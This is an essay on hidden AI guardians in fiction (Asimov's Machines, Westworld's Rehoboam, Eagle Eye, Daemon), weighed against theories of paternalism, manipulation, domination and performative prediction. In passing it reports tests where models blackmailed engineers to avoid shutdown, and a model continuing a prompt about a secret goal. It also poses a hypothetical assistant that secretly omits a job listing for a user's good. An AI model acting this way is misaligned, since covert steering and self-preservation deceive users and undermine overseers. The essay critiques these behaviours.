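# Hidden AI rule as tyranny in Westworld, Eagle Eye and Daemon, and what makes readers and language models see care or domination

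## Hidden guardians in fiction and the question these three stories raise

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) often include a machine that manages people's lives without telling them. In a typical case, a man wants a job, and a machine that holds records on him and everyone around him predicts that harm will follow if he gets it. The machine arranges for him not to get it. He never learns that it intervened, and he blames bad luck or some failing of his own.

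Covert steering means changing what people do or what becomes of them without their knowing that it is happening or who is behind it. Writers have presented it as both care and tyranny. In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), a machine eases an engineer out of his post, and the character who understands machines best is at peace with it. In the third season of the television series *Westworld* (2020), a machine shuts a former soldier out of decent work because of a forecast about him, and people revolt once they find out what it has been doing. It is not obvious why the verdicts are opposite.

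A hidden guardian is a fictional AI that covertly steers people for their own good, in a story that presents this as good. The physicist Max Tegmark calls this type the "Protector God" in his book *Life 3.0*, which sets out twelve possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The Protector God makes people happier while intervening only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. People can have that feeling without having any control. Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" also runs society for people's benefit, but everybody knows that it does, and most people approve.

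### Asimov's Machines

"The Evitable Conflict" is the fullest early statement of the approving view. Asimov published it in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and placed it last in the collection *I, Robot* the same year. In the story, set in 2052, four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each Region, and war and famine have ended. Human officials keep their titles, though one admits his post is largely a sinecure. The Machines count as robots, so they obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. Humans can no longer check how the Machines work, because engineers developed them in ten steps, using each artificial brain to design a more complicated successor.

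Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks a Machine to account for the steel, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." He tours the Regions and discovers that men connected with several of the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who resent taking direction from the Machines. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and make every executive swear he is not a member.

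Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, disagrees with him. She argues that disobedience achieves nothing, because a Machine treats an executive's habit of disobeying as data and adjusts its next answer to allow for it. The Machines also work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law has become a rule against harming humanity. Economic breakdown harms humanity most, and the most likely cause of a breakdown would be the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves for everyone's sake, and the Society threatens them. In her account, the Machines caused the failures themselves to remove their opponents from positions of influence.

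Their methods look gentle. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant in the East. The Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city without warning him to modernise or merge, so his business collapsed and he took a lesser job at the new plant. Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of the canal when part of the digging caved in. Officials put his data through the Machine again, and it gave a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca protested that the answer had changed and that he had followed the Machine faithfully. The officials assumed he was making excuses and offered him a subordinate position, and he quit.

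If Calvin is right, Villafranca was very probably telling the truth. The Machine would then have given him a bad answer, let the cave-in happen, and afterwards produced the good answer that discredited him. Nobody died, but making an honest man look incompetent or dishonest goes well beyond quietly withholding a job. The Machine would have done this for everyone else's benefit, not for Villafranca's. Asimov covers the episode in a few lines of cheerful grumbling from an official who cannot find his files.

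Byerley responds to the whole account with "How horrible!" and Calvin with "Perhaps how wonderful!" She can be content because Asimov has given her assurances that nobody outside fiction could have. Other characters have already ruled out faulty circuits and false data, so she need not doubt the Machines' competence. The First Law assures her of their motives and limits what they may do to any one person, which is why Vrasayana still earns a living. In the preceding story, "Evidence", Calvin argues that a robot in high office would be incapable of tyranny or corruption, and that it would conceal its nature because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. She makes this argument to Byerley, whom she believes to be a robot, and he is probably an example of the secret machine rule that horrifies him.

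The alternative in the story is also very bad. Byerley opens the conversation with a history of wars that each seemed inevitable, the last of them in an age of atomic weapons, and credits robots with ending the cycle. *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017), a thesis on *I, Robot*, connects the stories with Asimov's continued belief, despite the Second World War, that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict. "The Evitable Conflict" takes that belief nearly to its extreme.

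Calvin's most serious argument concerns freedom. When Byerley objects that humankind has lost its say in its own future, she replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces it did not understand. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Machines do something very like singling out their critics and arranging for their businesses to fail, which a drought cannot do. Asimov leaves much of the case against the Machines unanswered. Calvin concedes that her explanation is a guess, that nobody can now stop the Machines, and that they might be leading humanity towards a pastoral life or a caste system without telling anyone. But the reader never meets Vrasayana or Villafranca, who appear only in the reports of officials who think the two men have come to little harm, and this makes it easier to share Calvin's calm.

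### Rehoboam, ARIIA and the Daemon

Three later works put a machine with comparable ambitions in a much darker light.

Rehoboam appears in the third season of Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy's HBO series *Westworld*. This privately owned forecasting system directs the course of most people's lives while they believe they are choosing for themselves.

ARIIA is a secret Pentagon supercomputer in D. J. Caruso's film *Eagle Eye* (2008). It coerces two strangers by telephone into a plot to kill the president and nearly everyone in line for the office, because it has concluded that the government has become a danger to the people.

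The Daemon is a computer program in two novels by Daniel Suarez, *Daemon* (2006) and *Freedom™* (2010). A dying software designer set it to start running at the news of his death, and it kills people, recruits followers and takes over companies to replace the existing social order.

The two traditions are closer than their verdicts suggest. *Eagle Eye* grew out of an idea of Steven Spielberg's, inspired by another Asimov story, "All the Troubles of the World". But the Machines of 1950 and the ARIIA of 2008 behave differently. Asimov's Machines cause a few men to lose their positions, while ARIIA murders an officer and threatens a child. Someone who forgives the Machines and condemns ARIIA may be reacting to the killing and hardly at all to the secrecy. Or they may be reacting more to how the stories are told, since Caruso follows the people ARIIA is hunting and Asimov seats the reader beside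 a fire with two dignitaries. The three works raise the question of whether the killing, the secrecy or the telling sways the audience. Comparing finished stories cannot settle it, because they differ in too many ways at once.

### How a story reaches a language model

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also learn from such stories, because they get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable, and repeats this over a vast collection of text. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs roleplay characters*, illustrates the task with a moisturiser review that breaks off after "the difference is night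 and", which anyone who has read a few product reviews can complete.

Other continuations demand more of a model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short passage that a pretrained model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been quietly pursuing it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To continue this story, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Like the other stories, it involves someone secretly keeping a person out of a job, but David's reasons are selfish. Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way, which include real and fictional people and AI systems.

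A pretrained model only continues documents. To make a chatbot, developers give it a document written as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and let it write the Assistant's lines. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or conversations, to make those lines more helpful and less harmful. The Assistant is a character the model plays. According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly selects and refines this character from material already learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete this account is, and expect it may fit less well as the later stages of training grow longer.

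If they are even partly right, fictional machines matter, because one of the first things a model learns about the Assistant is that it is AI. *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers from Claude's maker, Anthropic, names HAL 9000 and the Terminator among the unwanted associations that come with the role. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock motive in stories of AI takeover. They argue that nothing in its later training is likely to have rewarded that goal. Because the researchers had planted the idea of a secret, the example shows that the model can produce the stock villain, but not how often it does so without such a prompt.

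The concern has a practical basis. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes tests in which models from several companies, facing fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* (Felton, 2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes such behavior to the way science fiction portrays AIs. But blackmailing someone to save oneself is very different from steering people for their own good, and a model could easily adopt one without the other.

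A language model's pretraining data contains books, news articles and forum discussions, so it may include a novel's full text along with plot summaries, reviews and arguments among fans. The data may cover a film or television series mostly through what people wrote about it. Julianne Moore's voice as ARIIA, or the music under a scene, appears in the text only where someone described it.

People who retell a story also tend to judge it. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a synopsis on a site for scholarly editions, credits the Machines with creating an "idyllic society". TV Tropes' *The Evitable Conflict*, an entry in a fan-written wiki, introduces the same work as one of the few in which Asimov has robots "taking over the world". Both descriptions are fair, but if a model had seen only one, the version of the story it encountered would depend on which. Reviews can also skip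 the moral question. Many critics of *Eagle Eye* complained that its plot was preposterous, which has no bearing on whether ARIIA was in the wrong.

### Judging the steering and imitating it

Evidence about how a reader or a model judges covert steering does not settle whether a model will come to steer people covertly. Anthropic makes a related point by comparing a child who learns to bully with a child who learns to play a bully in the school play. Their actions may look alike, but the second child is learning to act. Similarly, a model can write a persuasive speech for Rehoboam at a user's request and remain perfectly open with that user.

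A model can nevertheless learn to behave in a certain way from descriptions of that behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. However, those statements described the character the model was told to play, and Rehoboam is not the Assistant. A story about Rehoboam would have a similar effect only if the model treated Rehoboam as evidence of how an AI like the Assistant behaves.

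The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a model, asked for its opinion of *Westworld*, calls Rehoboam a tyrant and gives good reasons. The next day, a user who has mentioned a breakdown asks it for a list of job openings. The model leaves out the most stressful one for the user's sake and does not tell them.

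## Deciding what counts as care and what counts as domination

The model left the stressful job off the list for its user's benefit, and the user may even have been better off. Some people would call the omission tactful, and others would call it an abuse. Three ideas from philosophy help with such disagreements. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for their own good. Manipulation means influencing someone by getting around their judgment. Domination means having the power to interfere in someone's life at will without answering to anyone for it, even if that power is never used. The same act can count as one of these without counting as the others.

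### Overriding people for their own good

John Stuart Mill held that society may interfere with an adult only to prevent harm to others, which would rule out paternalism entirely. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asks whether Mill's arguments support so strict a rule. Dworkin's examples in a later article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how ordinary paternalism is, and how often it depends on concealment. A doctor tells a woman that her husband died instantly when his car went off a bridge, although his death was ghastly. A husband hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. On Dworkin's account, such acts are paternalistic when their only justification is that the person will be better off, and the person would prefer otherwise. Because the test is what the person would prefer, it can cover the widow, who cannot object to a lie she has not noticed.

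Dworkin separates pure cases, in which the people restricted are also the people who benefit, from impure ones, in which other people are restricted too. A ban on making cigarettes, for instance, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Much covert steering in fiction fits neither category. In "The Evitable Conflict" the Machines damage two men's careers for everybody else's benefit, and a machine that keeps a man out of a job to protect his future colleagues does the same on a small scale. Talk of "humanity's own good" makes it easy to forget that some people are harmed for the benefit of others.

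Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill's defence of liberty. The first, which is utilitarian, is that adults usually know their own interests better than outsiders do, so interference tends to make them worse off. This supports only a presumption against paternalism, since outsiders sometimes do know better. A fictional forecasting machine is designed to be such an outsider. It has everyone's records, and the author can decide that its forecasts are right. The second argument is that choosing has a value of its own, so a person whom others push into a good life has lost something, however accurate the machine's forecasts are.

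Dworkin thinks that even valuing choice leaves room for some paternalism, because a restriction now can preserve a person's ability to choose later. Even Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. Dworkin therefore asks which restrictions rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own ignorance or weakness of will. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. But Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever imposes a restriction, and expects them to use the method that restricts liberty least, even if it costs more. Omitting the job fails this last requirement, because the model could have listed every opening and mentioned that one of them looked stressful.

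### Getting round someone's judgment

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed their account of manipulation with online platforms in mind. They ask how an influence works on a person, and treat who benefits as secondary. In one of their examples, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings and that commissions will rise, or she can offer overtime pay. If both fail, she can threaten to sack people. The threat leaves the staff with hardly any choice, but they still understand their situation and make the decision themselves. Someone who manipulates them takes that away by influencing their decision without their knowledge.

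Two cases about drinking show why well-meant influence can still be manipulation. In the first, friends parade the finest martinis in front of a woman who loves them but ought not to drink. They tempt her, but she can see what they are doing and take it into account. In the second, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober and agrees that this was the better choice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that the second group manipulated her. The articles were true and the result was good, but she acted on a plan she knew nothing about. This harmed her autonomy, her capacity to act for reasons that she recognises as her own. Susser and colleagues accept that this harm may sometimes be worth causing, for example to rescue a kidnapping victim, but they still count it as a harm.

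The three philosophers apply the same test to Uber, the ride-hailing company. Its demand maps mixed current figures with predictions and so misled drivers about where they would earn more, which the philosophers call manipulative. Uber also pressured drivers by lining up the next ride before the current one ended, but drivers could see this happening. Hidden influence is more effective and more worrying when it draws on knowledge of a person's particular weaknesses, and a machine that watches everyone has a great deal of that knowledge.

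Some philosophers reject the idea that manipulation must be hidden. A blatant guilt trip looks manipulative to them, and one rival account defines manipulation as careless influence, which can be open. The hidden-influence definition also covers only influence on decisions, a limit that matters more for stories about machines. When a machine secretly has a man's job application rejected, it changes what happens to him without influencing any of his decisions. If he later concludes that he is no good at his trade and stops applying, the machine has manipulated him if it meant him to give up. Until he gives up, it has steered him covertly, and any wrong it has done him is something other than manipulation.

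### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes his idea of freedom from the Roman republic, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he says that for the Romans, having a boss made you unfree. His central example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Perhaps nobody will ever obstruct the slave, but he is still unfree because everything he does depends on his master's continuing permission.

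Pettit argues that freedom depends on whether anyone holds the power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critical study, quotes Pettit's answer that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful". A person who needs to keep someone pleased already lives under that person's will. Pettit compares the kindly master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. Mantzavinos (2021), in *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, has Pettit discuss an example that doesn't involve legal slavery, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband Torvald gives her a great deal of latitude that he could withdraw.

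In Pettit's current wording, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent who can interfere at will, or more or less at will, dominates the other person in that choice. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking about politics dominates that worker even during an election when he lets everyone speak. Trivial powers count for little. Pettit is concerned with basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house, associating with others and entering contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test.

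Under the theory, a person can be under another's power without knowing it. Someone who finds out years later that a stranger could have interfered in their life at will was not fully free at the time. The party with the power, however, must be aware of having it. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably achieves its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings, even if it only chooses among ready-made plans. He applies this to people and organisations, but a machine that forecasts and rearranges people's careers also seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a simple program could be aware of its own power. If it could not, whoever owns or controls it may still be dominating people.

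So a machine that only helps people is still their master if nothing outside it could make it stop. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applies this reasoning to a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than humans in almost every domain. He compares people under its care to the pets of kind owners. He rejects the objection that a friendly machine's power would not be arbitrary because it would act only in people's interests. Power is compatible with freedom, he argues, only if the people under it can challenge its decisions and, in the end, resist them.

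A guarantee that the machine will never want to harm anyone is harder to dismiss. Sparrow admits that this case strains ordinary ideas about freedom, but he thinks people would remain unfree as long as the machine could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine incapable of acting against them would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that fixing a machine's motives permanently would also make any mistake in its idea of what people need permanent. Susan Calvin trusts the First Law as a guarantee of this kind, though on her own account the Machines had already reinterpreted the law for themselves.

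### Arguments for accepting the kindly master

People want other things besides freedom, and a machine that ended war and famine might be worth a large loss of it. Pettit's example establishes that the slave lacks something, but not how much that is worth beside food or peace. Pettit can still distinguish a kind master from a cruel one, because he treats the likelihood of interference as a separate concern from whether someone holds the power at all. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become a machine's pets, though he calls the prospect a threat. The welfare argument is strongest when a story has really closed off the alternatives, and much weaker if the machine could have published its forecasts and let people act on them.

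Consent in advance can make the difference between care and domination. Simpson describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to hand it back no sooner than 24 hours after being asked. The friend interferes with the drinker's choices without dominating, because the drinker set the terms. Without that agreement, keeping the same timetable would be domination, even if the friend did it out of kindness. People could also agree not to know the details, as patients do when they join a medical trial without learning which drug they will get. But those patients know that there is a trial, who runs it and how to leave, and nobody can give that sort of consent to a machine they have never heard of.

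People might instead endorse the steering afterwards. Dworkin describes parental control partly as a wager that the child will come to see the sense of it. The wager is less convincing when a machine does the steering, because a machine that arranges people's work, friendships and information may also produce the gratitude that is supposed to justify its control. People also cannot endorse steering they never discover. If they do discover it, they have experienced only the life they were given, and must usually rely on the machine's account of how their lives would otherwise have gone.

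Simpson objects that Pettit's theory classes far too much as domination. Suppose a slave has three benevolent masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. If the goodwill of a single master cannot make a slave free, neither can the goodwill of these three. But everyone who lives among other people is in much the same position, since their neighbours could always combine against them. Simpson also imagines a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", drawing water in a village where upper-caste people used to lynch Dalits for it. Every villager has now sincerely given up caste, and he draws water without thinking of danger. On Pettit's principle that only external checks secure freedom, he is no freer than before. Simpson concludes that freedom as Pettit defines it is impossible, and that real freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

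Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, has raised a similar objection, and Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that has power over you now from one that might form. Neighbours who have never thought of combining are not an agent with power over you. Hostile customers in a café are such an agent if each knows that the others would back an attack on whoever has just walked in. This reply works well for strangers but less well for the three masters. None of the masters can count on a second to join him, so by this test they do not dominate the slave, but then his freedom seems to rest on their goodwill, which was not supposed to be enough.

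A single machine with the power to rearrange lives is much closer to the original kindly master, so the puzzle about groups is no defense of it. Simpson's conclusion might help a little. If other people's virtue can be part of what makes someone free, a defender of Asimov's Machines could say that the Machines' reliable good character should count too.

Kolodny thinks the deeper evil is subordination, which means ranking beneath another person. As Pettit presents the theory, subordination requires a relationship between human beings and some awareness of the difference in power. A secret machine is not human, and nobody feels inferior to it, so it subordinates no one. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but less so. Readers who share his view have less reason to object to a well-hidden guardian than readers who share Pettit's.

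### Covert nudging and the publicity test

The closest real debate to the one about hidden guardians is about nudges. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defines a nudge as a change in how choices are laid out that predictably alters behavior without forbidding anything or greatly changing financial incentives. For instance, a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level will sell more fruit. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, by Hansen and Jespersen, sets out the main defense of nudges. Its proponents argue that influence is unavoidable because people always choose in some setting, that nudges leave every option open, and that governments should use only nudges they could defend in public.

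The claim that influence is unavoidable does not justify every kind of influence. The food must be in some order, but nobody has to study one diner's weaknesses and arrange the shelves around them. The claim about open options also depends on people knowing about the nudge. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to take little effort or money to resist, but people cannot set out to resist a nudge they don't know exists. For this reason, some critics think a covert nudge is worse than an open ban, which people can at least see and campaign against.

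Defenders reply that complete openness is impossible. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think not, because smokers can roughly tell why the pictures are there. But the three would object if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to introduce the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. In their view, a nudge is manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness, and most nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's book are neither hidden nor exploitative.

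Thaler and Sunstein take the requirement of public defence, known as the publicity principle, from the philosopher John Rawls. It rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. They give a practical reason, that exposure would be embarrassing or worse, and a moral one they consider more important, that governments owe citizens respect. Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter version in 1795, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on publicity. Kant took it as a sign that a plan was unjust to people if it would fail once they knew of it, or if announcing it would provoke everyone's opposition.

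In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that a utilitarian may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this one of the strongest principled defences of secrecy. It would support a hidden guardian, because if people would be miserable to learn that a machine runs their lives, their misery is a reason not to tell them. More recently, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have challenged the publicity requirement, which Hooker defends against them in *Publicity in morality* (2010), holding that moral rules must be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's conduct to others. Sidgwick's argument also has a practical weakness, because only those who keep the secret can check whether keeping it does any good, and they have an interest in the answer.

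The test applies to policies, so it does not forbid every hidden act. A tax office can announce that it carries out surprise audits without saying whom it will audit next. A guardian could in principle pass in the same way if it could defend a policy of sometimes blocking job applications, on stated grounds, without telling the applicants. However, the test is hypothetical. A policy passes if an ideal public would accept it, even if no real public ever hears of it. A machine could therefore conclude that reasonable people would agree and never ask any of them. Pettit requires that people actually be able to contest the decision, so a policy that passes the publicity test can still be part of a system of domination.

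### Seven questions to ask of a fictional machine

1. Whose interests does it serve? Dworkin's account makes this the first thing to settle, because steering is paternalistic only if it is for the steered person's own good. Mill's principle is easier on a machine that blocks a man who would hurt his colleagues than on one that blocks a man who would only make himself unhappy. For Pettit, a machine with unchecked power dominates both men.

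2. By what means does it act? Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account separates argument, offers, threats and hidden influence. By their definition, a machine that openly threatens people coerces them and does not manipulate them, which may make it no better. A quietly rejected application may be neither coercion nor manipulation, but Pettit counts it as interference because it removes an option.

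3. What do the steered people know? They may know that the machine exists without knowing that it steers them, or know that it steers people without recognising a particular intervention. The answer matters most for manipulation and for the publicity test. Disclosure can end the manipulation and leave the domination untouched, since a slave who knows his master is still a slave.

4. Can they leave? Defenders of nudging rely on easy escape, and Kolodny also thinks it makes inequality of power less objectionable. For consent to carry much weight, people must be able to withdraw it, or must at least have agreed to a limit, as Odysseus did. An exit that nobody knows about is of no use to anyone.

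5. Who can correct or stop it? This is the central question for Pettit, and it remains even if the machine never errs. A utilitarian cares about a stop button mainly because machines make mistakes, and would see little need for one on a machine that made none. Pettit allows that social disapproval can sometimes restrain the powerful without any law, but it cannot restrain a machine nobody has heard of. If only the owner can switch the machine off, everybody else still has a master.

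6. What happens to those who resist? Pettit's theory makes this important because resistance is how people hold power in check, and Dworkin's because a restriction should be no harsher than it needs to be. The two can come apart. A machine that gives its opponents comfortable jobs far from any influence may satisfy someone who asks only for mild treatment, although it has removed the people who might have checked it. If nobody in the story ever resists, the machine's gentleness has not yet met a test.

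7. What results, compared with what would otherwise have happened? For a utilitarian this can settle the matter, even in favour of a machine that does badly on the other six questions. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum a good result may justify manipulation but does not cancel the harm to autonomy, and for Pettit it does not make anyone free. The fair comparison includes a world in which people had the machine's forecasts and made their own decisions. In fiction the author also decides whether the forecasts were right, so a happy ending is poor evidence that such a machine would deserve trust anywhere else.

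## Recording what Rehoboam does in Westworld

The first two seasons of *Westworld* take place mostly in theme parks, where rich visitors do as they please to "hosts", lifelike androids that repeat the same scripted days without knowing it. In the third season a host called Dolores Abernathy escapes into the human world of the 2050s and finds people living in much the same way. The technology company Incite owns Rehoboam, a huge computer that forecasts how each person's life will go. Employers and others treat people according to these forecasts, which makes the forecasts tend to come true.

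Two brothers from Paris, Engerraund and Jean-Mi Serac, built Rehoboam. They named successive versions of the machine after kings of ancient Israel. Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ pulls back the curtain on one of its most mysterious characters* traces the line from Saul through David and Solomon to Rehoboam, under whom the kingdom split in two. A viewer can answer all seven questions about the machine from the episodes, though the answers come out of order and some change.

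### The files and the closed doors

Rehoboam's forecasts come from personal data. In "The Absence of Field", the third episode, Dolores tells Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction and takes small criminal jobs through an app called Rico, that Incite fed the machine everyone's raw data before privacy laws existed. "Genre", the fifth episode, shows that Incite's founder, Liam Dempsey Sr., gave the brothers the data, and that they tested the system on financial markets before using it on human lives. The records include intimate moments, such as a transcript of what Caleb said to the person serving him in a diner the day his mother left him there, when he was eight. In "The Mother of Exiles", the fourth episode, Serac is also hunting for the data that the park's owner, Delos, secretly gathered on its guests, because he thinks it would complete his map of humanity.

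A poor forecast limits a person's opportunities. Caleb cannot get a better job than the one he has, and the files in "Genre" also record whether their subjects may marry or have children. In Philip Pettit's terms, this is interference, though mostly not manipulation.

Incite displays Rehoboam in the lobby of its headquarters, but people do not know that the machine decides which of them will rise. Caleb has no idea why nobody hires him until Dolores tells him.

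Her explanation also bears on whose interests the machine serves. She says employers will not invest in a man with a forecast like Caleb's, so they refuse him for business reasons, not for his own good. Serac's larger defence is that the system saves humanity, but that is also a reason to sacrifice Caleb for other people. On Gerald Dworkin's definition, the treatment of Caleb is therefore not paternalistic. Rehoboam fits the type of the hidden guardian badly, at least for people with bad forecasts, though those with good forecasts might see it differently.

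### A forecast that brings about its own outcome

Rehoboam forecasts that Caleb will die by suicide within ten to twelve years. SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3* quotes Dolores's objection that "by not investing, they ensure the outcome." Her point is that everyone refuses Caleb because of the forecast, and that their refusal makes it come true.

In *Performative Prediction*, the computer scientists Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Their first example is a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and so makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has forecast a jam there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, holds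 that such effects arise whenever a model's predictions concern people.

The usual remedy for a model that has gone wrong is to retrain it on newer data. With performative predictions the newer data already bear the mark of the old model, so Perdomo and colleagues ask where the retraining ends up. They write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the pattern of people and outcomes that appears once somebody uses the model, and ℓ for its error. A model is performatively stable if

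$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the smallest average error on the world its own use produced, so retraining it on that world returns the same model.

A hypothetical case shows why a match between forecasts and outcomes offers little comfort. Suppose a man would hold a steady job with probability 60% if an employer hired him now, and 20% if employers refused him. A system advises employers to refuse anyone with a forecast below 50%, and it starts with a mistaken forecast of 40% for men like him. Employers refuse a hundred of them, and a few years later about 20 have steady work. Engineers retrain the system on those records, the forecast drops to 20%, and employers keep refusing such men. From then on the forecasts match the outcomes, and an auditor who compared them would find nothing wrong. But the records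 include no men like him who were hired, so the auditor could not learn from them that hiring would have put about 60 of the hundred in steady work.

The 20% and 60% forecasts are both stable points, so the men's lives depend on which side of the line the first guess fell. If the system had begun with a guess of 55%, employers would have hired the men, about 60 would have kept their jobs, and retraining would have settled on 60%.

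Choosing between the two forecasts by accuracy would favour the one that ruins the men. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between it and what happens, counting a steady job as 1 and none as 0. On average, the 20% forecast scores an error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 60% forecast an error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The 20% forecast has the smaller error because it is easier to predict whether a man will find steady work when his chance is 20% than when it is 60%.

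Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the smallest error once its own influence is counted. Their example is a biased coin that leans towards whatever the forecaster predicts. Suppose it would land heads 70% of the time if the forecaster said 50%, and that every ten points added to the forecast add one point to the true chance. The stable forecast is then about 72%, which matches the true chance. But the forecast with the lowest average error is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the error because it pushes the coin towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, distinguish two ways a forecaster can improve its record. It can understand people better, which they call learning, or move people towards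 what it predicted, which they call steering.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining stabilizes if a small change to the model has only a small effect on the people it judges, and if the measure of error is well behaved. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. A cut-off breaks the first requirement, since moving a forecast from 51% to 49% can end a man's career. Even a model that passes very demanding checks may have caused the outcomes that confirm its predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* describes predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions no practical test can distinguish from the truth, and discusses whether such predictors are worth having.

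People don't have to use a forecast the way Rehoboam's clients do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a doctor who predicts a patient's illness in order to prevent it. A forecast like the one about Caleb is an obvious reason to offer a man help, and whoever made it should hope it proves wrong. The complaint against Incite is therefore mainly that people used the prediction to write Caleb off when they could have used it to help him, and less that the company made the prediction.

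Dolores may still be overstating her case, since she is recruiting Caleb and has no figure for how he would have done with a decent job. Her argument shows that the forecast would gain little support from coming true, but not that the system would have caused his death.

### The outliers and what Incite does to them

Serac calls people who do not fit the forecasts outliers. The season reveals most of what it shows about their treatment in its seventh episode, "Passed Pawn". Dolores takes Caleb to a facility in Mexico that houses Solomon, Rehoboam's predecessor. Solomon explains that the world always collapsed in its projections until Serac began removing outliers from the population, which also ensured that they left no children.

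*Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021), a study in the Chilean journal *Atenea*, includes killers and fanatics in the category, but also addicts, people with schizophrenia, the poor, and people who ask those in power too many questions. Serac's brother Jean-Mi was one of the first people in this category.

Staff at the facility try to "recondition" outliers so that they can return to society and behave predictably. They use augmented reality to make outliers doubt who they are and what has happened to them. According to The Ringer (2020), the treatment works on one patient in ten. Staff put the rest, unconscious, into a kind of cold storage, and the system lists them as missing or dead. TV Obsessive compares reconditioned people with the hosts, whose owners also rewrote their memories when they became inconvenient.

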